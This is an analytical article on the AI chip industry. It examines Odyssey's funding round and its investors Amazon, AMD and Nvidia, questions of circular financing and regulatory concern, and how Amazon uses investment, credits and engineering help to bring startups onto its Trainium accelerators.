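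An investor can also go on to buy the whole company. World Labs (2026) listed AMD and Nvidia as investors when it announced a $1 billion round in February. Seven months later, AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). Like Odyssey, World Labs builds what it calls world models and names robotics as a use for them, although Cameron says that almost all of Odyssey's main competitors are doing something different. After the purchase, AMD will own one of Odyssey's competitors while holding shares in Odyssey.

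Nvidia competes directly with Odyssey. It trained its own world model, Cosmos 3, on 20 trillion tokens of data, including 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model*. Cosmos 3 is open, so robot makers can adapt it to their own machines. When Odyssey released Odyssey-3, it compared the model's benchmark score with the scores of several other models, including one from Nvidia, Popa reported.

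Funding a competitor makes sense for Nvidia because it earns most of its money from chips. If Odyssey's models become more popular than Cosmos, Odyssey will need more accelerators, which Nvidia can try to sell it. Every accelerator Odyssey is known to have used before the Amazon deal came from Nvidia, so Nvidia also had a customer to keep.

In October 2026 Nvidia also invested in Reactor, which makes software for running world models faster and more cheaply and rents out the computing power to run them. Shao (2026), in *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models*, notes that this gives Nvidia a stake in the infrastructure as well as the models. Nvidia can profit from Reactor whichever company makes the most popular model.

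Nvidia also invests in companies that rent out its chips. By June 2026 it had put more than $40 billion into AI companies that year, according to Dina, including $2 billion into the cloud company Nebius. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is funding smaller cloud companies to create a "multipolar world". Amazon and Google buy many of Nvidia's chips but also design their own, so Nvidia has good reason to want more buyers that don't design chips.

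None of this gives an investor control over which chips Odyssey buys. An investment of $20 million, for example, would have bought about 1.4 per cent of the company at the June valuation, and a shareholder of that size would not normally have a say in the choice of supplier. Nvidia became a shareholder in February, but Odyssey still trained its next main model on Amazon's chips.

AMD's investment is not evidence that Odyssey will run its models on AMD's accelerators. A chip order needs its own contract, and no terms of any such contract with AMD or Nvidia are public. Latham & Watkins' notice covers only AMD's investment. According to the press release, Odyssey will use "other chips", but no maker is named. The several "compute deals" Cameron mentioned could be with AMD or Nvidia, or with cloud companies such as Crusoe.

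### Was the deal a vote against Nvidia?

The Next Web wrote that the round looked like "a vote against the market leader", because Odyssey had taken Nvidia's money in February and then turned to Amazon and AMD. It added that the deal was diversification rather than a complete break with Nvidia. Seeing the round as a vote against Nvidia depends on four claims, some of which have much stronger evidence than others.

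Nvidia was probably not left out of the round. Even if it did not invest, it may have thought the price too high or been content with the shares it had.

**Odyssey may have been moving its work off Nvidia's chips.** There was little sign of this in June, when its tools still ran on Nvidia's H200 and B200. There is better evidence now. Odyssey used Trainium3 to train Odyssey-3, and 송 reports that Odyssey and AWS raised utilization above 85 per cent in the most computation-heavy part of the work. That suggests more engineering effort than a company would need just to get spare capacity. But Odyssey's total use of computing has probably grown too, so it could be putting new work on Trainium while still buying as much from Nvidia as before.

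Money spent at AWS is only partly kept from Nvidia, because AWS is one of Nvidia's big customers and, as Haranas reported, promotes itself as a good place to run Nvidia's chips. If Odyssey rents B200s from AWS, some of its payment covers what Amazon paid Nvidia for the chips. Nvidia is also an AWS customer, and in its third-quarter results Amazon (2026) listed it among the companies that had signed new AWS agreements.

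Cameron says Odyssey chose Amazon because computing had become hard to get, rather than because it preferred Trainium. As OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity, deals that had been possible six months earlier stopped happening. Odyssey made computing "the problem to solve" in its fundraising and signed its compute deals as part of the round.

If chips are scarce, a company may take whatever chips it can get, so its choice is weaker evidence of which chip it prefers. Scarcity would also explain why Odyssey wanted several chip companies as investors at once.

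Cameron has an incentive to tell the story this way, because Amazon, AMD and Nvidia are all his shareholders and he would gain nothing by describing the deal as a rejection of one of them. But there is other evidence of strong demand. In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking up AI capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which comes to roughly 2.25 million a year. AWS's third-quarter sales rose 39 per cent from a year earlier.

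However, scarcity doesn't fully explain the choice of Trainium. If the early announcement was right that only a few companies would get the latest Trainium chips, those were scarce too. Odyssey had also reached high utilization on Trainium3 before it announced the deal, which gave it a technical reason to want more of those chips. A good price may have mattered as well.

Odyssey's reasons for using Amazon's chips will be clearer once chips are easier to get. If it then moves its live service to Trainium too, that will suggest it prefers Amazon's chips. If it trains its next main model on Nvidia's chips, the shortage was probably a large part of the reason.

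Amazon wanted to win business from Nvidia, but we can infer little about Odyssey's motive from that. GV, which Google's parent company funds, also invested. Google designs its own accelerators, and its DeepMind division builds a competing world model called Genie. It would be odd to treat GV's investment as support for Google's chips, and AMD's investment is no better as evidence of opposition to Nvidia's.

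### Is this circular financing?

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Here, Amazon buys shares in Odyssey, Odyssey pays AWS for computing, and Amazon reports the payments as sales. The worry is that Amazon's own money funds some of the demand for its products.

Suppose Amazon invested $50 million in Odyssey and Odyssey spent the same amount at AWS. Amazon would get its cash back but would have to provide the computing. In the third quarter, Amazon reported operating income of $17.8 billion on AWS sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of about 39 per cent. At that margin, AWS would make about $19 million in profit on Odyssey's spending, and the other $31 million would cover its costs. Amazon would therefore get a $50 million stake in Odyssey, about 3.4 per cent of the company, for a net $31 million. AWS would also report $50 million more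 in sales, and outsiders could not tell that Amazon had supplied the money.

The part of Amazon's investment that returns to it through AWS can't exceed the amount Amazon invested or the amount Odyssey spends at AWS. Neither figure is public. Odyssey would have needed accelerators even without Amazon's money, so the investment may have changed where it rented them more than how many it rented.

#### The regulators' concerns

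In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on three much larger partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the AI developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law but warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and staff, make it harder for the AI developers to switch providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lack.

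All three concerns could apply to Odyssey on a smaller scale. If only a few companies can get the newest Trainium chips, Odyssey's competitors may have to do without them. If Odyssey switched away from Trainium, it would lose some of the engineering work it has done for those chips, though it could keep its trained models.

The most serious concern may be that investors could learn private information about Odyssey. Amazon's engineers will learn how Odyssey's models work if they help to optimise them. AMD and Nvidia might also receive private information, since investors are often given financial reports and other confidential material. AMD is buying World Labs and Nvidia makes Cosmos, so both could use what they learned to compete with Odyssey. Odyssey may have limited what its investors can see, but the terms are not public.

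The Bank of England, which is responsible for the stability of the UK's financial system, also warned about AI financing in November 2026. The danger to financial stability is that one company's failure causes losses at the companies that supplied and funded it.

Odyssey sold shares in this round, so if the company failed, these investors would not be left with an unpaid loan. Amazon would still lose money on its shares, and AWS would lose Odyssey's future payments. With demand as strong as it was in 2026, AWS could probably rent the machines to someone else, but that would be much harder in a general AI slump, when many other customers were also cutting back. Central banks worry about losses that spread in this way, although Odyssey is far too small to cause much of that alone.

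#### How much could the money distort?

Natural Capital, an outside firm, led the round, so Amazon probably didn't set Odyssey's valuation. This partly answers the charge of circular financing, but it doesn't show that Odyssey would have chosen AWS without Amazon's investment. Natural Capital may also have been willing to pay more because Odyssey had secured a supply of chips, in which case its judgement wasn't completely independent of the Amazon deal.

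The size of the round is a better reply. AWS's third-quarter sales are equivalent to $184 billion a year, so even if Odyssey spent the entire round there within one year, its payments would come to

$310 million ÷ $184 billion ≈ 0.17 per cent

of annual sales. AWS takes in that much in about 15 hours. If Odyssey instead spent half the money there over two years, the annual share would be about 0.04 per cent.

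Amazon's own chips are a smaller business, so Odyssey's spending would make up a larger share of revenue there. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) puts revenue from these chips at more than $25 billion a year. If Odyssey spent the whole $310 million on them in one year, that would be at most about 1.2 per cent of this revenue. If it spent half over two years, the share would be at most about 0.3 per cent a year. The $25 billion includes Amazon's general-purpose processors and networking chips as well as Trainium, so Odyssey's share of Trainium revenue alone would be higher.

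Amazon could also report a profit if its Odyssey shares rose in value. It recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic this way in the third quarter of 2025. But even if Amazon had bought all $310 million of Odyssey's shares and they had doubled in value, the pre-tax gain would have been only about 1.5 per cent of the $20.7 billion net income Amazon reported a year later.

Odyssey's payments are therefore too small to create a misleading picture of Amazon's finances. Amazon's commitment to invest up to $83 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI, about 45 per cent of a year's AWS sales, may be large enough to do so.

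With Odyssey, the bigger risk of distortion is in Amazon's marketing. Amazon's June article used Odyssey as its main example of world-model startups choosing Trainium over other chips, but did not mention that Amazon had just invested in the company. A customer's choice of chip is weaker evidence of the chip's appeal when the customer has already taken money from its maker.

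## How Amazon wins AI startups to Trainium

Amazon offers startups such as Odyssey investment, free computing, engineers' time and publicity, partly to get them to try Trainium. It could instead rent them Nvidia's GPUs, which most AI developers already know how to use.

### Why Amazon wants other companies to use its chips

Amazon should pay less for an accelerator it designs than for one it buys. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 and about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. Trainium3 is slower, so the table also shows each price divided by peak speed, assuming that the $53,000 covers one GPU as fast as a B200.

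| | Trainium3 | Nvidia GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated price | $20,000–25,000 | $53,000 |
| Price per trillion 8-bit operations a second | $8–10 | $12 |
| Price per trillion 16-bit operations a second | $30–37 | $24 |

Trainium3 is cheaper for 8-bit arithmetic and more expensive for 16-bit. If these are selling prices, Amazon's own cost is lower, because it doesn't pay itself a profit margin. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that competing chip companies' large markups give Amazon a huge opportunity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that owning the chip gives AWS "structural cost advantages", according to Millward (2026) in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*.

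AWS does most of its computing for other companies, so Amazon gets the full saving from Trainium only if those companies rent the chips. More users also spread the cost of designing the chip. If a new generation cost $3 billion to design, for example, that would add $6,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 500,000, but only $1,500 in a run of 2 million.

Amazon also wants to depend less on Nvidia. AWS is still buying millions of Nvidia's GPUs, but it can bargain harder if its customers will accept an alternative. Using Trainium doesn't avoid the chip shortage, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both companies' chips. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model work, has said getting enough supply from TSMC will be the main challenge for Trainium4.

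Outside customers give Amazon's chip designers information as well as money. In a September talk described in Amazon (2026), DeSantis said that every generation of Amazon's chips began with a customer's problem. The designers use data from Amazon's and its customers' real workloads rather than benchmarks. This fits Ron Diamant's remark that Odyssey's input will help to develop Trainium. But most of Trainium4's design was probably settled by the time of the Odyssey deal, since AWS presented the chip less than six months later. Odyssey is therefore more likely to influence Amazon's software or a later chip.

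Amazon will soon have another reason to want well-known users, because from late 2027 it plans to sell Trainium systems for customers to install in their own data centres. In December 2025 it moved Annapurna Labs, its chip design unit, into an organisation under DeSantis that reports to Jassy instead of the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues say the unit now has its own profit and loss account. It can therefore grow by selling to companies that don't use AWS, and those companies will want evidence that Trainium works for someone other than Amazon.

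### How big the Trainium business is

Amazon's revenue figures for its chips usually combine Trainium with Graviton, its general-purpose processor, and other products. The most quoted numbers measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | When Amazon gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion a year | Revenue from all of Amazon's custom chips | Jassy's shareholder letter for 2025 |
| $50 billion a year | What the chip business might earn if it sold its chips, including to AWS | The same letter |
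| $225 billion | Outstanding contracts for Trainium | First half of 2026 |
| More than 20-fold | One year's growth in revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton | October 2026 |
| $578 billion | All outstanding AWS contracts | October 2026 |

The first two figures come from Rallies' *AWS Trainium Chips Deliver 30-40% Better Performance*, and the last two from 鲍's (2026) account of the October earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. By October, annual revenue from the chips had passed $25 billion. TechSpot suggests it could reach $100 billion by the time Amazon ships chips to outside buyers, but that projection starts from the hypothetical $50 billion.

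The $225 billion figure, which The Irish Times attributes to Jassy, is promised future business. It equals 9 to 11 years of revenue at $20 to $25 billion a year. Amazon will have to install far more chips before it can collect most of the money.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for most of it. In 2026 Amazon made large deals with both companies, agreeing to invest in them in deals that also committed them to buying from Amazon.

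| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $8 billion before 2026, and up to $25 billion more under an April 2026 deal | Up to $50 billion, under a February 2026 deal |
| Promised spending at AWS | More than $100 billion over ten years | $100 billion over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion |
| Computing capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium |

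Amazon has committed to invest a total of $83 billion in the two companies, which have promised to spend more than $238 billion in return. Their promised spending exceeds the $225 billion Trainium total because it also covers other AWS services and some Nvidia GPUs. If Odyssey spent its entire $310 million round on Trainium, it would add about 0.14 per cent to that total.

### What Amazon offers startups

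Amazon's model for winning startups through investment is its deal with Anthropic. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips to build future models. The Odyssey deal has the same two parts on a much smaller scale. But an investment doesn't guarantee that a startup will use only the investor's chips. Nvidia invested in the coding startup Poolside in 2024, and Poolside still planned to expand its use of Trainium.

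In June 2024 AWS promised $230 million in credits to startups working on generative AI. Part of this went to an accelerator programme that offered 80 startups up to $1 million each. Credits like these generally work on any AWS machine, so they bring startups to Amazon's cloud but not necessarily to Trainium.

A lower price is the more direct way to sell Trainium. Jassy claimed in his shareholder letter that the chips give 30 to 40 per cent better price-performance than comparable GPUs. This means that a customer gets 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computing for the same money. The bill for a fixed amount of work would fall by somewhat less:

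1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 23 per cent, and 1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 29 per cent.

A saving of that size could easily disappear if the startup's engineers had to spend months rewriting its software. The saving is more attractive to a company with a large computing bill, because the engineering costs about the same whether the company rents 100 chips or 10,000.

Poolside seems to have received early access to Trainium2. It moved its spending to the chip in October 2024, according to Capital Brief's *Inside Amazon's quest to build an AI chip empire*, but AWS did not launch it until December. Startups may find early access harder to get in future. Jassy wrote in his letter that Trainium4 was already largely reserved, well over a year before the first UltraServers with the chip are due to enter service.

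Amazon helped the startup Reactor, which Nvidia later backed, move a model to Trainium. The work began in March 2026, and with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI coding agents, the model was running within a couple of months. Reactor co-founder Bryce Schmidtchen said he was surprised by how quickly Trainium was improving. But Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips, according to TechSpot.

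Amazon can offer a startup's models to its own customers through Bedrock, an AWS service for using AI models over the internet. Poolside uses Bedrock to run its coding models on Trainium. The potential audience is large, and Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Amazon also promotes startups in articles and at conferences, as it did with Odyssey in June and December 2026.

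Odyssey is known to have received two of the five, and may have had the rest.

| What Amazon offers | Did Odyssey get it? |
|---|---|
| Investment | Yes, in June 2026, but the amount is not public |
| Credits and discounts | Unknown |
| Early access to chips | Expected, according to an early version of its announcement, but not confirmed |
| Engineering help | Very little before June 2026; the companies then agreed to work together |
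| Joint selling and publicity | Publicity, certainly; the companies have promised joint selling but published no results |

### Results from other startups

Amazon's June article about Odyssey also promotes four other startups. Only Poolside has a named comparison, which comes from its co-founder, Eiso Kant, rather than Amazon.

| Startup | Result on Trainium | Compared with | Source of the claim |
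|---|---|---|---|
| Poolside | Better value for money, with no figure | Nvidia chips it had been using | Poolside |
| Decart | Four times the performance for live video | Unnamed "conventional chips" | Amazon |
| Splash Music | Training costs up to 50 per cent lower | Not given | Amazon |
| Neura Robotics | No measured result | Not given | Amazon |

Poolside's case is the most informative about cost. For much of 2024 it spent nearly $1 million a month on Nvidia chips at a data centre owned by IREN, an Australian-founded company. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 700 chips running constantly. Kant then moved the spending to Trainium2 because he thought it gave better performance for the price. Poolside was redirecting its own money, which makes its choice better evidence than that of a company spending free credits, although Kant was also selling his models through AWS and had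 a reason to speak well of it.

Poolside kept using Nvidia chips after the move. Kant said the company used both, and in October 2025 Poolside announced a plan to rent more than 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs from the cloud company CoreWeave. Amazon's June 2026 article mentions Poolside's inference on Trainium but not its training.

Decart's result is closest to Odyssey's work, because Decart makes video that responds to users as they watch. When Trainium3 went on sale in December 2025, AWS described the result as four times faster than GPUs at half the cost. That description leaves unclear whether "half the cost" means the hourly price of a chip or the total bill for the same video. Decart got eight times as much video per dollar if it means the hourly price, but twice as much if it means the total bill.

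It is also unclear which GPU Decart used for comparison. A Trainium3 running at 80 per cent of its 8-bit peak performs about 2,014 trillion operations a second. If that is four times what the GPU achieved, the GPU performed about 503 trillion. That is 25 per cent of an H100's peak, which is plausible, but only 11 per cent of a B200's. If the test used equal numbers of chips and the same number format, and arithmetic was the main limit, the GPU was probably an H100 or something older. It could also have been a newer GPU with badly tuned software.

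The figure for Splash Music, which makes AI tools for creating music, is hard to interpret. "Up to" 50 per cent could describe its best training run or a typical one, and part of the saving could come from changes to its model or software that would also have helped on a GPU. Neura Robotics, a German maker of humanoid robots, has a partnership with AWS and uses Trainium, but Amazon gives no performance figure for it.

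The best outside evidence that Trainium3 is good value is the SemiAnalysis benchmark that compared it with Nvidia's GB300. The benchmark was not completely independent, because Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*).

The benchmark also measures very different work from Odyssey's. Its first dataset came from 393 sessions in which people used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A typical request contained about 142,000 tokens of input and produced only 444 tokens of output. A world model may receive only a short instruction and then have to generate video for several minutes. There is no comparable public test of world models on Trainium3 and Nvidia's chips.

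### Buying Decart's software and engineers

On 23 November 2026 Amazon announced that it would buy Decart's optimisation software and hire its three founders and their team. The reported price was about $7.5 billion, roughly 24 times Odyssey's funding round. Dina (2026) reports in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* that Amazon will pay in its own shares and that the payment depends on meeting targets over five years. Amazon is not buying Decart's AI models, and the deal still needs regulatory approval.

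Besides Amazon, Decart had negotiated with Anthropic, which walked away from advanced talks, and with Nvidia, which declined to reopen negotiations, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026).

The software helps AI models run efficiently on Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Peddie (2026), in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium*, sees the purchase as an attempt to reduce Nvidia's advantage among developers, who already know its tools. Amazon's decision to pay billions for a team that specialises in moving models between chips suggests that it still considers software a serious obstacle for Trainium, even after the past year's improvements.

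Odyssey could benefit from the purchase, because Decart's engineers know how to run live video on Trainium and Amazon could build their methods into software that every customer can use. Odyssey has not publicly said that it runs live video on Trainium. Amazon also loses one of its more impressive examples of an outside company that chose Trainium, since most of the people behind Decart's result will now work for Amazon.

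### Complaints about Trainium

Early versions of Trainium attracted few large customers. In 2023, AWS's largest customers used it only 0.5 per cent as much as they used Nvidia's GPUs, according to an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider. The figure for Inferentia, Amazon's separate chip for inference, was 2.7 per cent. The document attributed the low use to "challenges adopting" the chips, partly because Nvidia's were so appealing.

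In November 2025, Business Insider reported on another internal document, from July 2025, about startups' experiences with Trainium. Cohere, which makes language models, found that the first two generations of Trainium performed worse than Nvidia's H100. It also complained that access to Trainium2 was very limited and service was often interrupted. Stability AI, which had named AWS its preferred cloud provider in 2022, found Trainium2 slower to respond than the H100 and less competitive on cost.

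These complaints deserve more weight than most of Amazon's success stories, because the companies made them privately to their supplier and had little to gain from exaggerating. Stability AI's complaint is especially relevant to Odyssey because Stability AI generates images and video, and response time matters even more for a live world model. But both companies were describing chips older than Trainium3.

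AWS also had a wider problem with startups. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, published in 2025, divides customers for AI chips into two main groups. The biggest AI developers rent huge numbers of machines and manage them themselves. Startups and research institutes rent fewer machines and want the cloud company to supply software that divides the work among them. SemiAnalysis found that AWS had performed worse than rival AI clouds, and its explanation covered both groups.

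### What had changed by late 2026

Much of the improvement since then is in the software. Chen and Patel explain that Trainium had suited inference better than research because a company serving customers can use the same model for months, which gives its engineers time to tune the software. Researchers constantly change a model's design and need many different operations to work without special effort.

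Trainium's older software made this difficult. It collected PyTorch operations, compiled them together and ran them later, but researchers usually expect each operation to run immediately so they can find mistakes. Researchers also had to add special commands to their training code and use unfamiliar tools to split work across chips.

The newer software, TorchNeuron, runs operations immediately and supports PyTorch's standard tools. In principle, a developer can move much of a program to Trainium by changing the device name from "cuda" to "neuron". AWS hired the engineer who led similar work for Google's TPUs. It tests its software automatically, using up to 80,000 processor cores. Chen and Patel prefer AWS's tool for finding slow code to Nvidia's and AMD's.

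AI coding agents have also become good at writing instructions for Trainium, which helped Amazon develop two ways of using the chip. Diamant's team offers large customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI detailed control, because they will work hard for the last 5 per cent of performance. Other customers can use tools that convert PyTorch code automatically. The converted code should work but may not be fully efficient, which is a bigger problem for Odyssey than for a company that can let its users wait. If a live model takes 60 milliseconds to simulate 50 milliseconds, it falls further behind with every step.

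Commentators still disagree about Amazon's progress. In the first week of December 2026, Xie and colleagues wrote that it had "finally proven itself" in chips, while The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* called AWS a laggard in both chips and models. They may partly be judging different things, since Trainium3 can be good value for the companies that use it while Google remains ahead in attracting customers.

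### How Google, AMD and Nvidia compete for startups

Amazon's competitors use many of the same methods. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in cloud credits over two years. Nvidia's Inception programme is free to join and gives startups training and discounts without taking equity. AMD provides some free computing to developers and invests in companies that use its chips.

Some startups with enough money to choose their chips have picked Amazon's competitors. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, would use its TPUs. Reuters reported at about the same time that Google's parent, Alphabet, and Nvidia had both invested in the startup. Like Odyssey, Safe Superintelligence was backed by both the supplier of the accelerators it had agreed to use and a company that sells competing ones.

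Some AMD customers do work similar to Odyssey's. Luma AI makes video generators, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Amit Jain, said that about 60 per cent of its inference ran on AMD's chips. Another startup, Zyphra, trained a language model entirely on AMD GPUs in 2025. AMD designed its software to resemble Nvidia's CUDA, so developers can often convert low-level CUDA code to run on AMD's chips, whereas they usually have to rewrite it for Trainium.

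These cases show that Trainium is one of several workable alternatives to Nvidia. Each startup had different software, prices and access to chips, so their choices aren't enough to determine which alternative is best for a world model.

### What Odyssey is worth to Amazon

Odyssey is more useful to Amazon as an example than as a source of revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI are best known for language models, and a robotics or video company might reasonably doubt that a chip suited to those models would suit its own work. Amazon can now answer that doubt by pointing to Odyssey-3.

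Odyssey's example only partly supports Diamant's claim that Trainium suits many kinds of model, because Odyssey-2 Max, the last model whose design the company described, is a transformer, like most language models. A company with a very different kind of network would learn less from Odyssey's success.

Amazon also chooses which customers to write about, so its success stories don't show what share of the startups that tried Trainium got good results. Amazon has not published how many gave up. The Cohere and Stability AI complaints became public through a leak, so there may be other disappointed customers that outsiders don't know about.

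Odyssey's team may also be unusually skilled. Its engineers reached 80 per cent utilization with little help, and Decart's engineers did similar work well enough that Amazon bought their software and hired them. Other startups may be more like Reactor, which needed Amazon's help and still works mostly on Nvidia's chips.

Coding agents could narrow this gap. If they can write and test kernels well, startups will need fewer specialists to get good performance from Trainium. But the same agents could also rewrite the software for Google's or AMD's chips, which would make it easier to leave. Amazon would then have to keep startups mainly through price and supply.
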